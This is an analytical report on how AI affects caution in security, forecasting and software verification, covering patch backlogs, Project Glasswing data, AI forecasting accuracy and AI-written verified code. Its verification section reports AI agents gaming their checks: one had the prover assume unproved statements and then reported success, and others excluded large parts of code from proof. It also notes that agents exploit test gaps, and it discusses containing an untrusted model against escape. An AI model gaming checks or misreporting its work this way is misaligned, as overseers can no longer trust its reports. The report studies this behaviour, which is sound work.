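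An attacker only has to find a flaw, build a working exploit and reach a target that has not installed the patch. Building the exploit may be difficult, because modern software has several layers of protection and many flaws are useless in practice. But an attacker needs only one exploit that works, and can skip the search for a flaw by comparing the old and new versions of a program to see what a patch changed. A flaw found this way is an n-day, meaning that it is already public, whereas a zero-day is a flaw unknown to the software's maker.

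AI has lowered the cost of finding software flaws more than the cost of checking and fixing them. Pesoli and colleagues note that a thousand runs of Anthropic's Mythos Preview model on one operating system cost under $20,000 and produced several dozen findings. In a separate project on the Firefox browser, 112 reports from an earlier Anthropic model led to 22 confirmed vulnerabilities. Pesoli and colleagues assume that an expert would need between half an hour and two hours to check each report, at $100 to $250 an hour, so checking all 112 would have cost between $5,600 and $56,000. This estimate makes it plausible that checking now costs as much as searching.

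Suppose a software project receives four genuine flaw reports a week and can patch five. If reports and repairs arrive at random, as in standard queueing models, a flaw waits an average of 1/(5 − 4), or one week, for its patch. If AI then raises discovery tenfold and doubles the speed of patching, the project receives 40 reports a week and patches 10, so the backlog grows by 30 a week. After a year the backlog is about 1,560, and a flaw that joins the end of the queue will wait three years.

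The project is still repairing more than twice as many flaws as before, about 520 a year instead of 208. The flaws in the backlog were always in the code, but they are more dangerous now because attackers can find them too. Good triage would remove much of this danger. If only four of the 40 weekly reports are dangerous, and the team can identify them and patch them first, those flaws will wait about 28 hours on average instead of the original week. But if the team labels 20 reports a week as urgent, even the urgent queue will keep growing.

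Speeding up every defensive step may not be enough either. *Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (Cosandal, Etcibasi and colleagues, 2026) models flaws that draw more attackers the longer they stay open. In the starting case, attackers exploit each flaw 34 times on average before its patch arrives. When AI doubles the rates at which attackers are recruited and defenders discover and patch flaws, the average becomes infinite. Patching is now fast enough, but the number of attackers grows faster than defenders can discover the flaws, and a few flaws that stay hidden for a very long time dominate the average. The result depends on holding fixed the rate at which each attacker exploits a flaw and then leaves. In a variant where flaws attract less attention as they age, the average stays finite.

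### Project Glasswing

In April 2026, Anthropic started Project Glasswing, which gave about 50 organisations early access to Mythos Preview so that they could search their own software for flaws before similar models became widely available. Anthropic also used its models to search open-source projects. Coopersmith (2026), in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, recorded the open-source counts for May, and Anthropic (2026) has since updated them:

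| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Open-source projects concerned | 281 | 680 |
| Flaws Anthropic knows maintainers have patched | 97 | 629 |
| Patched, as a share of reported | 6% | 12% |

Between those dates, there were about 149 new reports and about 23 new patches a week. The number of reported flaws without a known patch tripled, from 1,499 to 4,458. A backlog also formed before the reporting stage, since Anthropic's models had produced 37,966 candidate flaws by November and outside security firms had reviewed only 6,376 of them.

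In May, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) gave three reasons for the low number of patches: most reports were recent, some maintainers release patches without announcing them, and the people who repair software were already overloaded. A serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average, and some maintainers had asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly. The first reason was weaker by November, when all the reports made by 22 May were more than five months old. Even if all 629 known patches were for flaws reported by that date, they would cover only about 39% of them.

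Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, a security company, doubts that Anthropic's data are reliable. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) compares the dashboard with Anthropic's ledger of individual findings. In late summer the dashboard counted 421 patched flaws and the ledger only 202. The ledger also had 245 withdrawn entries, which made Garrity question the company's claim that over 90% of reviewed findings were real. Of the findings that both Anthropic's model and software maintainers had rated, the model rated 91.5% high or critical in severity and the maintainers only 51.3%.

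Overrated severity seems the most damaging of these criticisms, because a maintainer with a long queue needs to know which flaws to patch first. The withdrawals are harder to interpret, because Anthropic withdraws an entry both when it retracts a finding and when it only edits the details, according to its *About this dashboard* (2026). But Anthropic counts a finding as real even if it is a duplicate or a flaw that maintainers will probably never fix, so its latest figure of 94.2% overstates how many findings were useful. It also lowered some of its totals in November after discovering that many reported findings duplicated others. The counts are good enough to show that reports far outnumber patches, but not to measure how much safer the software has become.

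Companies that repair their own code have fixed flaws much faster. Businesses using a publicly available Anthropic model patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks, and Anthropic says this was largely because they didn't have to go through volunteer maintainers. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws that Mythos Preview had helped it find in a single version of Firefox. It connected the model to its existing systems for testing, removing duplicates, checking patches and releasing them.

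These figures aren't directly comparable, since the 2,100 flaws may have been easier to fix and came from many companies at once. But the contrast is large, and it is what we would expect if Anderson's argument is right. A company that finds a flaw in its own product has the staff to repair it, controls the release and loses customers if it does nothing.

### What attackers have done so far

Epoch AI, a research group, found that 21 major software organisations publicly disclosed more than 3.5 times as many serious flaws in June 2026 as in their busiest month before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Some of that rise may be due to greater interest in looking for flaws, as well as better tools.

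Attacks have risen too, but more slowly. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026), whose main figures appear in Markovic's *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (2026), reports that monthly disclosures doubled from 5,045 in January 2026 to 10,740 in August. Google saw attackers exploit 141 flaws in those eight months, or about 18 a month, compared with 127 in all of 2025, or about 11 a month. Zero-days account for about three of the seven extra flaws a month, and most of the rest are n-days. Google's researchers think attackers may be using AI to work out exploits from patches and public announcements, which may be easier than finding new flaws.

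Google observed attacks using only 0.23% of the flaws disclosed in 2026. But attackers exploited 75 flaws that Google considers high-risk, up from 28 in all of 2025, so the percentage is low partly because so many minor flaws were disclosed.

In July, *VulnCheck State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) examined flaws that researchers had found with AI. Attackers had exploited 14 of 1,061, or 1.3%, about the same share as for flaws in general. Across all flaws, the number exploited within 31 days of publication held steady at roughly 200 per half-year, even as disclosures rose sharply. Garrity concluded that better models were, for now, more likely to help defenders. VulnCheck and Google use different records of attacks, so the 1.3% and the 0.23% are not directly comparable.

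The 1.3% eases the fear that each flaw AI finds will quickly turn into an attack. But it is weak evidence of how much AI helps attackers, because an attacker who finds a flaw with AI does not publish it or credit the model. Many of the 1,061 flaws were also recent, and attacks often begin months after disclosure. Google's *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses* reports at least one zero-day exploit that Google believes an attacker developed with AI. The attacker planned to use it widely, and Google thinks finding it first may have prevented this.

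### Before and after release

Finding flaws helps a cautious actor most when nobody relies on the product yet. Suppose cryptographers propose a new method for making digital signatures, which prove who sent a message or issued a software update. An AI model then finds an attack that halves the method's key strength. Each bit of key strength doubles an attacker's work, so halving a strength of 128 bits would divide that work by 2^64. Because nobody has adopted the method yet, the designers can simply withdraw it.

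When someone finds a flaw in a security method before it is in use, there are no users to warn or computers to update, and attackers gain nothing from the announcement. If the method already protected software updates on millions of devices, developers would have to rush to replace it before attackers exploited the flaw.

BeyondTrust, whose products let staff control computers remotely, faced such a race in February. A defender's AI agent found a serious flaw in the products. Markovic reports that one group of attackers was exploiting it within four days of public disclosure, and five more joined within a week.

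Better flaw-finding makes caution before release less of a competitive disadvantage. A software maker that once needed three months to test a product thoroughly might need only three weeks, so it loses less ground to a rival that skips the tests. The rival can use the same tool, but it has to wait for the results and fix the flaws it finds, which it was unwilling to do before. However, a maker could use the saved time to ship more code instead, and customers cannot easily tell which of two products was better tested. Machine-checked proofs that a program meets its specification could help customers judge this.

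After a patch is released, the advantage goes to whoever moves fastest, and some traditional forms of caution become dangerous. A hospital that tests every update for two weeks before installing it is sensibly trying to avoid broken equipment, but that delay would have exposed it to all six groups that attacked BeyondTrust's products. Anthropic advises organisations to shorten such tests and to use protections that do not depend on any one patch arriving in time, such as requiring a second proof of identity at login.

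Keeping a flaw secret now gives maintainers less time to fix it. *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline* (Schneier, 2026) quotes an open-source developer whose AI agents, given only a rough idea of what a flaw was, found it before its patch was public. If attackers can also find flaws from rumours, the 90 days that maintainers traditionally have to fix a flaw privately may be too long. Shortening this period would put even more pressure on the volunteers who already cannot keep up.

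### Early access for defenders

Giving defenders a capable model before everyone else is meant to let them reach the safer end of Garfinkel and Dafoe's curve before attackers can use such models. In *Defending Your Enterprise When AI Models Can Find Vulnerabilities Faster Than Ever*, written for Google, deSouza (2026) similarly expects AI to make code harder to exploit than ever, but only after a risky transition. In May, Anthropic argued that other companies would soon build models as capable as Mythos Preview, and that nobody, itself included, had safeguards strong enough to prevent their misuse. If defenders use their head start to fix flaws, attackers will have fewer to find once such models spread.

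How much a head start helps depends on the speed of patching. In the queue example, a six-month head start would let the project find 1,040 flaws and patch 260, leaving 780 in place when attackers got the tool. Doubling the speed of discovery again would not help, but doubling the speed of patching would remove another 260. Early access therefore does most for organisations that can fix what they find, and the Firefox and open-source figures suggest that this ability is uneven.

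The choice of recipients matters for the same reason. Total effort is most useful when it goes into widely used software. Glasswing's first partners build software that billions of people use, so a repair by one of them protects customers who did nothing. But an attacker who finds those products well defended can turn to a smaller one. A reader of Schneier's post quoted the same open-source developer, who asked for access for the team behind OCaml, a programming language, because small maintainers did not have the best models. Where security depends on the weakest link, giving small maintainers a model and someone to help with the repairs could be worth more than giving a better model to a company that already has a security department.

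The head start may also be shorter than it looks. Models that anyone can use already find many flaws, though not the most difficult ones. VulnCheck points out that the security company AISLE had found and fixed a flaw in OpenSSL, which encrypts much of the internet's traffic, well before Anthropic reported it. When others can find the same flaws, each private discovery is less valuable, and a long queue of unfixed flaws is more dangerous because attackers may already know about them.

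Even so, early access seems better than releasing the model to everyone at once, provided that the developer can keep it out of attackers' hands in the meantime. The developer gives up sales while it waits, and most of the benefit goes to other people, so by Anderson's argument we should expect too little of this kind of caution. A rival can also cut the early-access period short by releasing a similar model without restrictions. A developer that holds a model back for six months would improve safety more if it spent some of that time, and some money, helping the people who write the patches.

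## Forecasting

In the 1980s, the psychologist Philip Tetlock noticed that respected analysts disagreed fundamentally about how the Cold War was going and what would happen next (Harford, 2026, *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*). He began collecting and scoring experts' predictions. His later tournaments identified superforecasters, people whose predictions are consistently more accurate than most. AI systems can now predict many kinds of events about as well as superforecasters do, and far more cheaply. If some actors are reckless because they are too optimistic, good forecasts might make them more careful.

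### Scoring forecasts

The usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score. It is the square of the gap between the probability a forecaster gave and what happened, which counts as 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it did not. For a forecast of 90%:

- If the event happens, the score is (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01.
- If it does not, the score is (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81.

Lower Brier scores are better, and a forecaster who always answers 50% scores 0.25. Forecasters get the best expected score by reporting the probability they actually believe. Someone who believes an event is 70% likely can expect to score 0.21 by reporting 70%, but 0.25 by exaggerating to 90%.

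Scores on different sets of questions aren't comparable, because some sets are harder. Superforecasters averaged 0.086 on 16 US Senate races in November 2026, compared with 0.101 for the prediction market Polymarket, according to Good Judgment's *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026). On other questions, superforecasters have scored about 0.04.

### How AI forecasters work and how good they are

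The forecasting platform Metaculus describes a simple AI forecaster in *FutureEval Spring Results*. A program searches the internet for news about a question and passes a summary to a language model. It tells the model to consider how much time is left, what will happen if nothing changes, and how the answer could turn out to be yes or no, and to keep in mind that the world usually changes slowly. The program runs this five times and combines the answers. More elaborate systems split a question into smaller ones, discard old or irrelevant search results, collect forecasts from several models, and use another model to weigh their reasoning.

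In 2025, the best model on ForecastBench, an ongoing test of AI forecasters, had a Brier score of 0.101, while superforecasters had 0.081 (lower is better). The Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* projected that AI would catch up in late 2026. By July 2026, slightly earlier than projected, several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, according to the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The best system, from the company Cassi AI, also ranked above superforecasters on prediction-market questions, which often require judgement about one-off events.

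Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions and so has a stake in the answer, disputes this. In *Not So Fast*, it objects that ForecastBench compares new AI systems with forecasts that superforecasters made in 2024. The institute adjusts statistically for the different questions, but agrees that the adjustment becomes less reliable with time. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, raises another problem. ForecastBench gives forecasters the current market price, and none of the 527 it had tested by August reliably beat that price, although Cassi's system and the superforecasters came close. A system could therefore do well on these questions largely by copying the market, which would be little use to a government asking about a danger that no market covers.

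Metaculus runs a more direct comparison, in which ten professional forecasters and the ten best bots answer the same new questions. The score is 100 times the natural logarithm of the probability the bots gave the actual outcome, divided by the probability the professionals gave it. The bots scored −20 in the second quarter of 2025, which means they typically gave the actual outcome about 18% less probability than the professionals did. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a score of −0.26, a difference of about a quarter of one per cent, which is far too small to be statistically significant. Four of the professionals still beat every individual bot.

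In two tests with different weaknesses, the best AI forecasters did roughly as well as the best people on this kind of question. The larger change may be in cost. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) notes that a team of superforecasters costs thousands of dollars and takes weeks, while prediction markets cover only questions of general interest. A small regulator can now use AI to get forecasts on its own concerns.

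### The unilateralist's curse

The main reason to expect forecasting to help the cautious comes from *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016). They consider groups in which any member can take an action that affects everyone. In 1859, for instance, many people could have released rabbits in Australia. Thomas Austin, a landowner, imported some because he thought a few could do little harm, and their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland. The most optimistic person in effect decided for everyone. Bostrom and colleagues call this the unilateralist's curse, and it can arise even if everyone wants what is best for all.

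Suppose five actors are considering an action whose true value to the world is −1. Each estimates that value with an independent, normally distributed error, and acts if the estimate is positive. With a standard error of 1, each has an 84% chance of holding back. The chance that all five hold back is 0.84⁵, or about 42%, so the chance that somebody acts is 58%. If better forecasting halves the standard error to 0.5, each actor has a 97.7% chance of holding back, and the chance that somebody acts falls to 11%.

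Actors could reach the same 11% without better forecasts by agreeing to act only when their estimates exceed 1. Bostrom and colleagues recommend this kind of caution, and calculate the threshold for actors who have the same expectations about how good such projects usually are. In their example it is 0.54 for two actors and 1 for four. They also suggest that actors defer to a majority vote or to existing institutions.

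Such restraint also stops some good projects. If an action's true value were +0.5 and all five actors required an estimate above 1, there would be a 16% chance that nobody took it. With the smaller error and no raised bar, that chance would be about 1 in 10,000. Better forecasting therefore lets cautious actors, who were holding back because they were unsure, go ahead when a project is good. Reckless actors gain less from this because they never held back.

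This also partly answers the best-known objection to the curse. Bostrom and colleagues admit that many valuable things began with people who ignored their peers, such as Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers about the Vietnam War. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* treats that concession as evidence against their case for conformity. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people in the past may have been too deferential for other reasons, so the curse could have brought them closer to the right level of independence. Accurate forecasts are easier to defend than conformity because they would have discouraged Austin without requiring Ellsberg to follow the majority.

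The curse works in reverse when any one party can block something good. Suppose five laboratories must all accept a common rule worth +1, and each refuses if its estimate is negative. The chance that at least one refuses is again 58% with the larger error and 11% with the smaller. Better forecasts could therefore help with safety agreements as well as individual restraint, provided that the laboratories judge an agreement by its value to everyone.

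### Shared models and different values

The example assumes that the five actors make independent errors and want the same thing. Changing either assumption changes the result considerably. The table gives the chance that at least one actor takes the harmful action, except in the majority-vote row, which gives the chance that at least three of the five favour it.

| | Standard error 1 | Standard error 0.5 |
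|---|---|---|
| Five actors, independent errors | 58% | 11% |
| Five actors, one shared forecast | 16% | 2% |
| Five actors, independent errors, majority vote | 3% | 0.01% |
| Five actors, independent errors, one with different values | 92% | 98% |

If all five rely on the same model, the chance that anyone acts falls from 58% to 16%, because only one forecast can go wrong instead of five. But when that forecast is wrong, all five act together. If the action were to deploy AI with an undetected flaw, all five developers would be running flawed systems at once. A majority vote wouldn't help either. It would reduce the chance of approving the harmful action to 3% if the five forecasts were independent, but with a shared model the chance stays at 16%, the same as for one actor alone.

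AI forecasters already have much in common. The top ten independent bot makers who answered Metaculus's spring 2026 survey all used recent models from OpenAI's GPT-5 family, and nine used GPT-5.4. In the summer tournament, a team of all 274 bots scored −12 against the professionals, far worse than the ten best bots. Independent errors would largely cancel in a group that large, so the weaker bots probably make many of the same mistakes. A regulator that wants a second opinion on a laboratory's forecast should therefore use a different model and different sources, even if they are slightly less accurate.

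In the last row of the table, one of the five actors gains an extra 2 units from the action, perhaps in profit or military advantage, and cares about that gain as much as about the harm. The action is then worth +1 to that actor. It acts 84% of the time with the larger error. With the smaller error it acts 98% of the time, because it is less likely to misjudge the action as not worth taking. Better forecasts therefore raise the chance that at least one of the five takes the harmful action from 92% to 98%.

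Forecasting helps with recklessness that comes from underestimating danger, but it can also make actors who don't care about the danger more effective. Real disagreements often involve both different expectations and different interests. A laboratory's leaders may expect less danger than outsiders do and also stand to gain more from going ahead. A shared forecast could help show which difference matters, since a company that accepts a high estimate of danger and proceeds anyway can no longer say that it expected no harm.

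### The easiest events to forecast

Developers can improve a forecasting system quickly if they soon find out which predictions were right. Typical questions in the spring Metaculus tournament were how many cars Tesla would deliver that quarter and whether OpenAI would file for a stock market listing by mid-March. All the questions resolved within about five months. Traders and companies timing a product launch want to know such things. A general planning next week's operation also gets quick feedback on similar predictions.

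Rare disasters provide very little evidence about which forecasters are accurate. Suppose one forecaster puts the chance of a catastrophe at 1% a year and another puts it at 2%. After 30 years without one, the evidence favours the first forecaster by only about 1.4 to 1. Developers also cannot safely assume that skill on ordinary questions carries over to rare disasters. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes an analysis of about a million questions from four forecasting platforms. The platforms' probabilities generally matched how often events occurred, but they were systematically biased in some highly consequential areas.

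A cautious actor also needs conditional forecasts, such as how likely an accident would be if it released a model now and if it waited three months. Alexander reports that in a Forecasting Research Institute test about a year earlier, AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. Researchers at the institute expect gradual improvement but think the systems are still worse than top superforecasters at conditional questions.

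Even an accurate conditional forecast may not show an actor what its decision would cause. If companies tend to delay models that are already causing trouble, delayed models may have more accidents than others even though the delays prevented some. Nobody learns what would have happened under the other choice, so nobody can score a forecast of it. The institute is therefore testing AI forecasters on Freeciv, a strategy game in which researchers can reload a saved position, change one decision and observe what happens. Predicting those effects correctly would be a good sign, but the game has fixed rules and no unfamiliar technologies.

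The most reliable forecasts currently cover the next few months, and they are at least as useful to hasty actors as to cautious ones. Accurate long-range forecasts would help cautious actors more, because a hasty company has less use for a warning about the next decade.

Whether a forecast makes developers more cautious also depends on what it predicts. A company holding back a model because it fears a 5% chance of disaster may release it if a better forecast puts the chance at 1%. News that a rival is close behind can make a leader cut safety, as the race models showed. A cautious government may therefore prefer to publish forecasts of danger but keep forecasts of who is winning private.

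### Forecasts of AI progress

Actors deciding how fast to develop AI particularly want to know when it will reach and surpass human abilities. If their forecasts converged, they could at least plan for the same future. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey from April and May that asked when most of its panel would agree that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. The survey defines AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour.

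The median expert and the median superforecaster each gave an 80% chance of AGI before 2100. Assuming it arrives by then, the median expert's date was 2050 and the median superforecaster's was 2047. Without that assumption, both dates would be later, with the experts reaching a 50% chance of AGI in roughly the late 2050s.

Leaders of AI laboratories expect AGI much sooner. In October 2026, The Free Press Journal reported that Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, expected AGI within two to three years. In November, according to Digg, his co-founder Shane Legg put the chance of "Minimal AGI" before 2028 at 65%.

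Part of this difference comes from definitions. Legg's milestone is modest, as its name suggests, while the institute's includes a cost limit and requires a panel's agreement. But Hassabis means a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities, which doesn't sound much easier than the institute's version. So he and the median expert probably really disagree, by about two decades. He may know more about unreleased models, but he also has a commercial interest in optimism. The survey is also half a year older than his remarks, which matters given how quickly AI is changing in 2026.

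The groups in the survey have moved closer together. In mid-2025 and again in spring 2026, the institute asked its panel to rate how important AI would be by 2040 on a ten-point scale where electricity is an 8. Among people who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, which halved the gap. Individual forecasters have also tended to revise in the same direction. In *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* (2026), everyone who revised a forecast between January and April 2026 moved it earlier, whereas only one person had done so in 2025. Forecasters who respond to the same news may converge without becoming more accurate.

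Forecasters have a poor record on AI so far. In the spring survey, experts and superforecasters predicted the longest software tasks AI could complete with 80% reliability by the end of 2026, measured by how long the tasks take a human expert. Their medians were 3.4 and 3.5 hours, up from 1.5 hours when the survey opened. Before the survey closed, Anthropic's Mythos Preview had reached 3 hours and 6 minutes. In the summer, according to Alexander, top human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Problem, one of seven famous problems in mathematics, by the end of the year. It had solved one by November. One such miss could be chance, but Alexander argues that forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year, and repeated errors in one direction are hard to explain as bad luck. Some of the experts he consulted deny that forecasters have a special problem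 with AI.

People who agree about dates might still disagree about what to do. METR (2025) worked with the Forecasting Research Institute on a pilot survey of eight experts and ten superforecasters because people disagreed about what measurements of AI's ability to do AI research implied. Some thought automating this research would transform the economy, and others doubted it. An actor in the first group might see AGI in 2029 as a reason to slow down now or to build it before anyone else.

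### What intelligence agencies did with good forecasts

Forecasts can help only if somebody acts on them, and US intelligence agencies' experience is discouraging. In 2010 they set up a prediction market on their classified network. Participants traded contracts that paid out if an event occurred, so a price of 60 out of 100 implied a 60% chance. About 4,300 people made roughly 190,000 forecasts. From 2010 to 2015, the agencies' research arm also paid for a forecasting tournament. The Good Judgment Project, led by Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, won it by training forecasters, putting them in teams and giving more weight to the best ones' forecasts. Its forecasts were more accurate than the prediction market's.

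Stastny and Lehner (2018), in *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports*, compared the US intelligence community's prediction market with traditional analysis. They took 99 forecasts from 41 well-regarded intelligence reports and asked experienced analysts what probability each report implied. On average, the market's probabilities were 0.114 closer to the truth, on a scale from 0 to 1. *Too soon to tell if the US intelligence community prediction market is more accurate than intelligence reports* (2019) objects that the market's forecasters had volunteered, received clear feedback and could revise their predictions. These advantages make it harder to credit the market itself for the difference in accuracy, but an agency that wanted better forecasts could have given its analysts the same advantages.

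The agencies hardly used either project. Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz (2022) found in *Obstacles to Harnessing Analytic Innovations in Foreign Policy Analysis* that finished intelligence reports cited the projects about twice a year. No agency would take long-term responsibility for the market, and its funding ended in 2020.

Samotin and colleagues interviewed 25 national security professionals to find out why. Of these, 60% pointed to bureaucratic politics, such as analysts who had built careers on their expertise and had no reason to promote an alternative to it. Decision-makers' lack of interest in probabilities came up in 56% of interviews, and 48% of interviewees said that people did not know how accurate the forecasts were. Only 8% mentioned difficulty of use, and only 8% mentioned a lack of transparency. These percentages are rough because the researchers mainly asked how to make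 future projects last and inferred the obstacles from the answers. Still, judging by these answers, a more accurate or convenient forecaster would probably have changed little.

AI forecasters remove the need to recruit thousands of participants, but officials who didn't use a prediction market's 30% estimate probably won't use an AI's either. A company or fund that loses money by ignoring good forecasts has a stronger reason to use them. Alexander thinks people who work on AI safety will also be easier to persuade than politicians, and could quickly start using forecasts of AI progress in their policy and funding decisions. But most of them already worry about AI, so better forecasts would reduce recklessness less among them than among the optimists racing to develop it.

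## Checking software and AI systems

An official who receives a forecast has to decide whether to trust it, because nobody can verify it until later. Other claims can be checked immediately. Finding a factor of 8,051 by trying the prime numbers in order takes 23 divisions, but anyone given the answer, 83 × 97, can confirm it with one multiplication. When work is much easier to check than to produce, cautious buyers and regulators can use it even if they don't trust the people or AI systems that produced it. Formal verification brings this advantage to software by using machine-checked proofs to show that a program meets a written specification.

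### How a machine checks a proof

Take a program that sorts a list of numbers.

1. Somebody writes the specification: the output must be in ascending order and contain exactly the same numbers as the input.
2. A person or an AI system writes the program.
3. A tool works out which statements must be true for the program to meet the specification. These are called proof obligations.
4. A person, an AI system or an automatic solver looks for a proof of each obligation.
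5. A checker goes through each proof and accepts it only if every step follows from a short list of logical rules.

Unlike a test, which tries particular inputs, a proof about a program covers every possible input. In proof systems such as Isabelle, Lean and Coq, users need to trust only a small checker at the core. An AI system can propose thousands of bad proofs without harm, because the checker rejects them.

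The specification needs more care. If its author forgot the second half, a program that always returned an empty list would pass.

Mathematicians often avoid this problem because the statement they want to prove is short and already agreed on, whereas each new program needs its own specification.

### The cost of verified software

Until recently, people had to write most proofs about software by hand. The best-known example is seL4, a microkernel, which is the small core of an operating system that controls what other programs may do. According to Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind it, seL4 had 8,700 lines of C and 600 of assembly, and the original proof covered 7,500 of the C lines. The proof was 200,000 lines long, about 27 for each line of code it covered. The project took about 25 person-years. About 12 of those went into verifying the kernel itself, and most of the rest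 went into tools and proof libraries.

Automatic provers used to be too unreliable to replace this labour. *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (2026) reports that earlier systems for Coq proved between 12% and 48% of the theorems they attempted. The 48% figure came from a set of only 118 theorems. On two sets of more than 10,000, the success rates were 32% and 40%. The paper's approach gives a whole theorem to Claude Code, an ordinary programming tool, without restricting how it writes the proof.

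AI agents can now write and verify entire pieces of software. *Vero* (2026), a test of this ability, analyses 82 complete solutions. The agents chose a design early and spent the rest of their budget on proofs. When a proof got stuck, they kept working on it rather than rewriting the program to make it easier to verify. Two of Anthropic's models were still writing proofs when time ran out, so their scores partly reflect speed.

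*The Prover Is the Judge* (Philipp, 2026) describes AI agents that wrote and verified cryptography and networking software under a human supervisor, who wrote no code or proofs. Three modules took about 16 hours of supervision and €150 in AI fees. One of them, an encryption method called FrodoKEM, took six hours of supervision, while a junior developer had needed six weeks to produce a comparable program and proof. Philipp estimates that the agents cut human time by a factor of 20 to 40, with the lower figure allowing for review and for preparing the agents' instructions.

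That range comes from a single comparison with a junior developer. The agents also proved much less than the seL4 team did. For most modules, their proofs rule out errors such as reading outside the permitted memory, but don't show that the program computes the right answer. Even so, the agents completed every module they attempted, and a saving much smaller than twentyfold would make verification affordable for many more products.

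### The market for lemons

A careful software maker benefits from cheaper proofs only if someone will pay for careful software. In *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970), the economist George Akerlof explained why buyers may not pay for quality even when they want it. Sellers of used cars know which cars are bad, but buyers don't. Buyers therefore offer the price of an average car, owners of good cars refuse to sell, and the average quality of the cars for sale falls.

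The same can happen with software. Suppose half the copies on sale are careful work, which costs $80 a copy to make and is worth $100 to a buyer. The other half are careless work, which costs $30 and is worth $40. Buyers who cannot tell them apart will pay at most the average value, $70. The careful makers would lose $10 a copy at that price, so they leave the market, even though buyers value their work at $20 more than it costs to make. Buyers then realise that only careless copies remain, and pay no more than $40.

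Now suppose careful makers can prove the quality of their product. They can charge up to $100 for a certified copy, which lets them spend up to $20 a copy on the proof. If the proof costs $50 a copy, they won't buy it. If AI cuts that cost twentyfold, to $2.50, they return to the market. Careless makers can use the same prover, but their product won't pass until they fix it, so being careful remains an advantage even when everyone has the tool.

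Buyers in Akerlof's market want quality because they bear the loss if they choose badly. In a shared disaster, most of the loss falls on other people, so buyers may not pay extra to prevent it. Insurers that pay for harm to third parties could charge less to cover certified software, and regulators could require certificates for uses such as hospital equipment. Such a requirement would have been hard to justify when verifying a few thousand lines of code took person-years.

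The check must also screen out careless makers. If they can pass it too, and half of all certified copies are carelessly made, buyers will again pay only $70.

### Correct proofs of the wrong specification

Philipp found defects in software that had passed every proof. In a program for SSH, a method of logging in to remote computers, an agent combined four values to make each encryption key but swapped two of them. None of the properties to be proved concerned their order. The initial exchange between the two computers seemed to work, and the error appeared only when the program failed to exchange the first encrypted message with OpenSSH, an independent program. A routine in the FrodoKEM program was correct for the smallest version of the method but wrong for the larger ones. Standard test cases for the larger versions exposed the error.

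Agents also weakened the check. One agent could not prove some of the required statements, so it told the prover to assume them and then reported success. After the supervisor forbade this, agents excluded large parts of the code from proof. The supervisor could not ban all exclusions because the prover cannot analyse some code, such as the part that handles network connections. A buyer therefore needs an expert to read both the specification and the list of things the proof takes for granted. For Philipp's software, that list includes the compiler, which translates the program into instructions for the processor, and the source of random numbers. In *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel*, Klein, Andronick and colleagues removed the need to trust the compiler for seL4 by proving that the processor's instructions match the C code.

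Someone writing a specification for SSH can consult a published standard, but nobody can yet write a specification for a safe general AI model. People can ask such a model almost anything, and the harm an answer does depends on who reads it and what they do next. The same instructions for growing a virus could help a vaccine researcher or an attacker. David Dalrymple and colleagues proposed in 2024 that developers prove their AI systems harmless within a detailed mathematical model of the world. *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) leaves open whether any strong form of this approach will be ready before developers deploy such systems. The model of the world would also have to be right, and a mistake in it could go unnoticed, like the swapped values in SSH.

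Proofs look more promising for the software that surrounds an AI model. Klein and colleagues also proved that seL4 enforces its rules about which programs may access what. A laboratory that ran an untrusted model on such a kernel could rule out some kinds of escape without knowing the model's aims. A person could still let the model out, and a modern computing cluster runs far more code than seL4 contains. But this kind of verification would fairly clearly favour cautious developers, because hasty ones have little use for stronger containment.

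### Checkers as training signals

Developers can also use a checker to train more capable models. A model attempts a problem many times, the checker marks each attempt as right or wrong, and training makes the successful approaches more likely. Nobody has to mark the answers by hand, so the process can run millions of times.

Training with automatic checks can improve a model substantially. In January 2025, the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek reported that it had trained a model, R1-Zero, by reinforcement learning with automatic checks of its answers to mathematics and programming problems. The model's score on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a competition for school students, rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. That gain came from the whole training run, including the computing power used, and in a subject where answers are unusually easy to check. The mathematics checks compared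 final answers with known ones and did not use formal proofs. The result is therefore weak evidence of how much checkers speed up AI development in general, and weaker evidence of what proof checkers would add.

That addition depends on how much better proofs are than the tests laboratories already use. *SWE-Proof* (2026) provides specifications and proofs for 500 real programming tasks because ordinary tests have gaps, which AI agents can exploit by writing code that passes without solving the general problem. A check without those gaps would make the code safer, but it would also be a better training signal. The method used to build *SWE-Proof* also works on a second set of tasks, so the supply of such problems could grow quickly.

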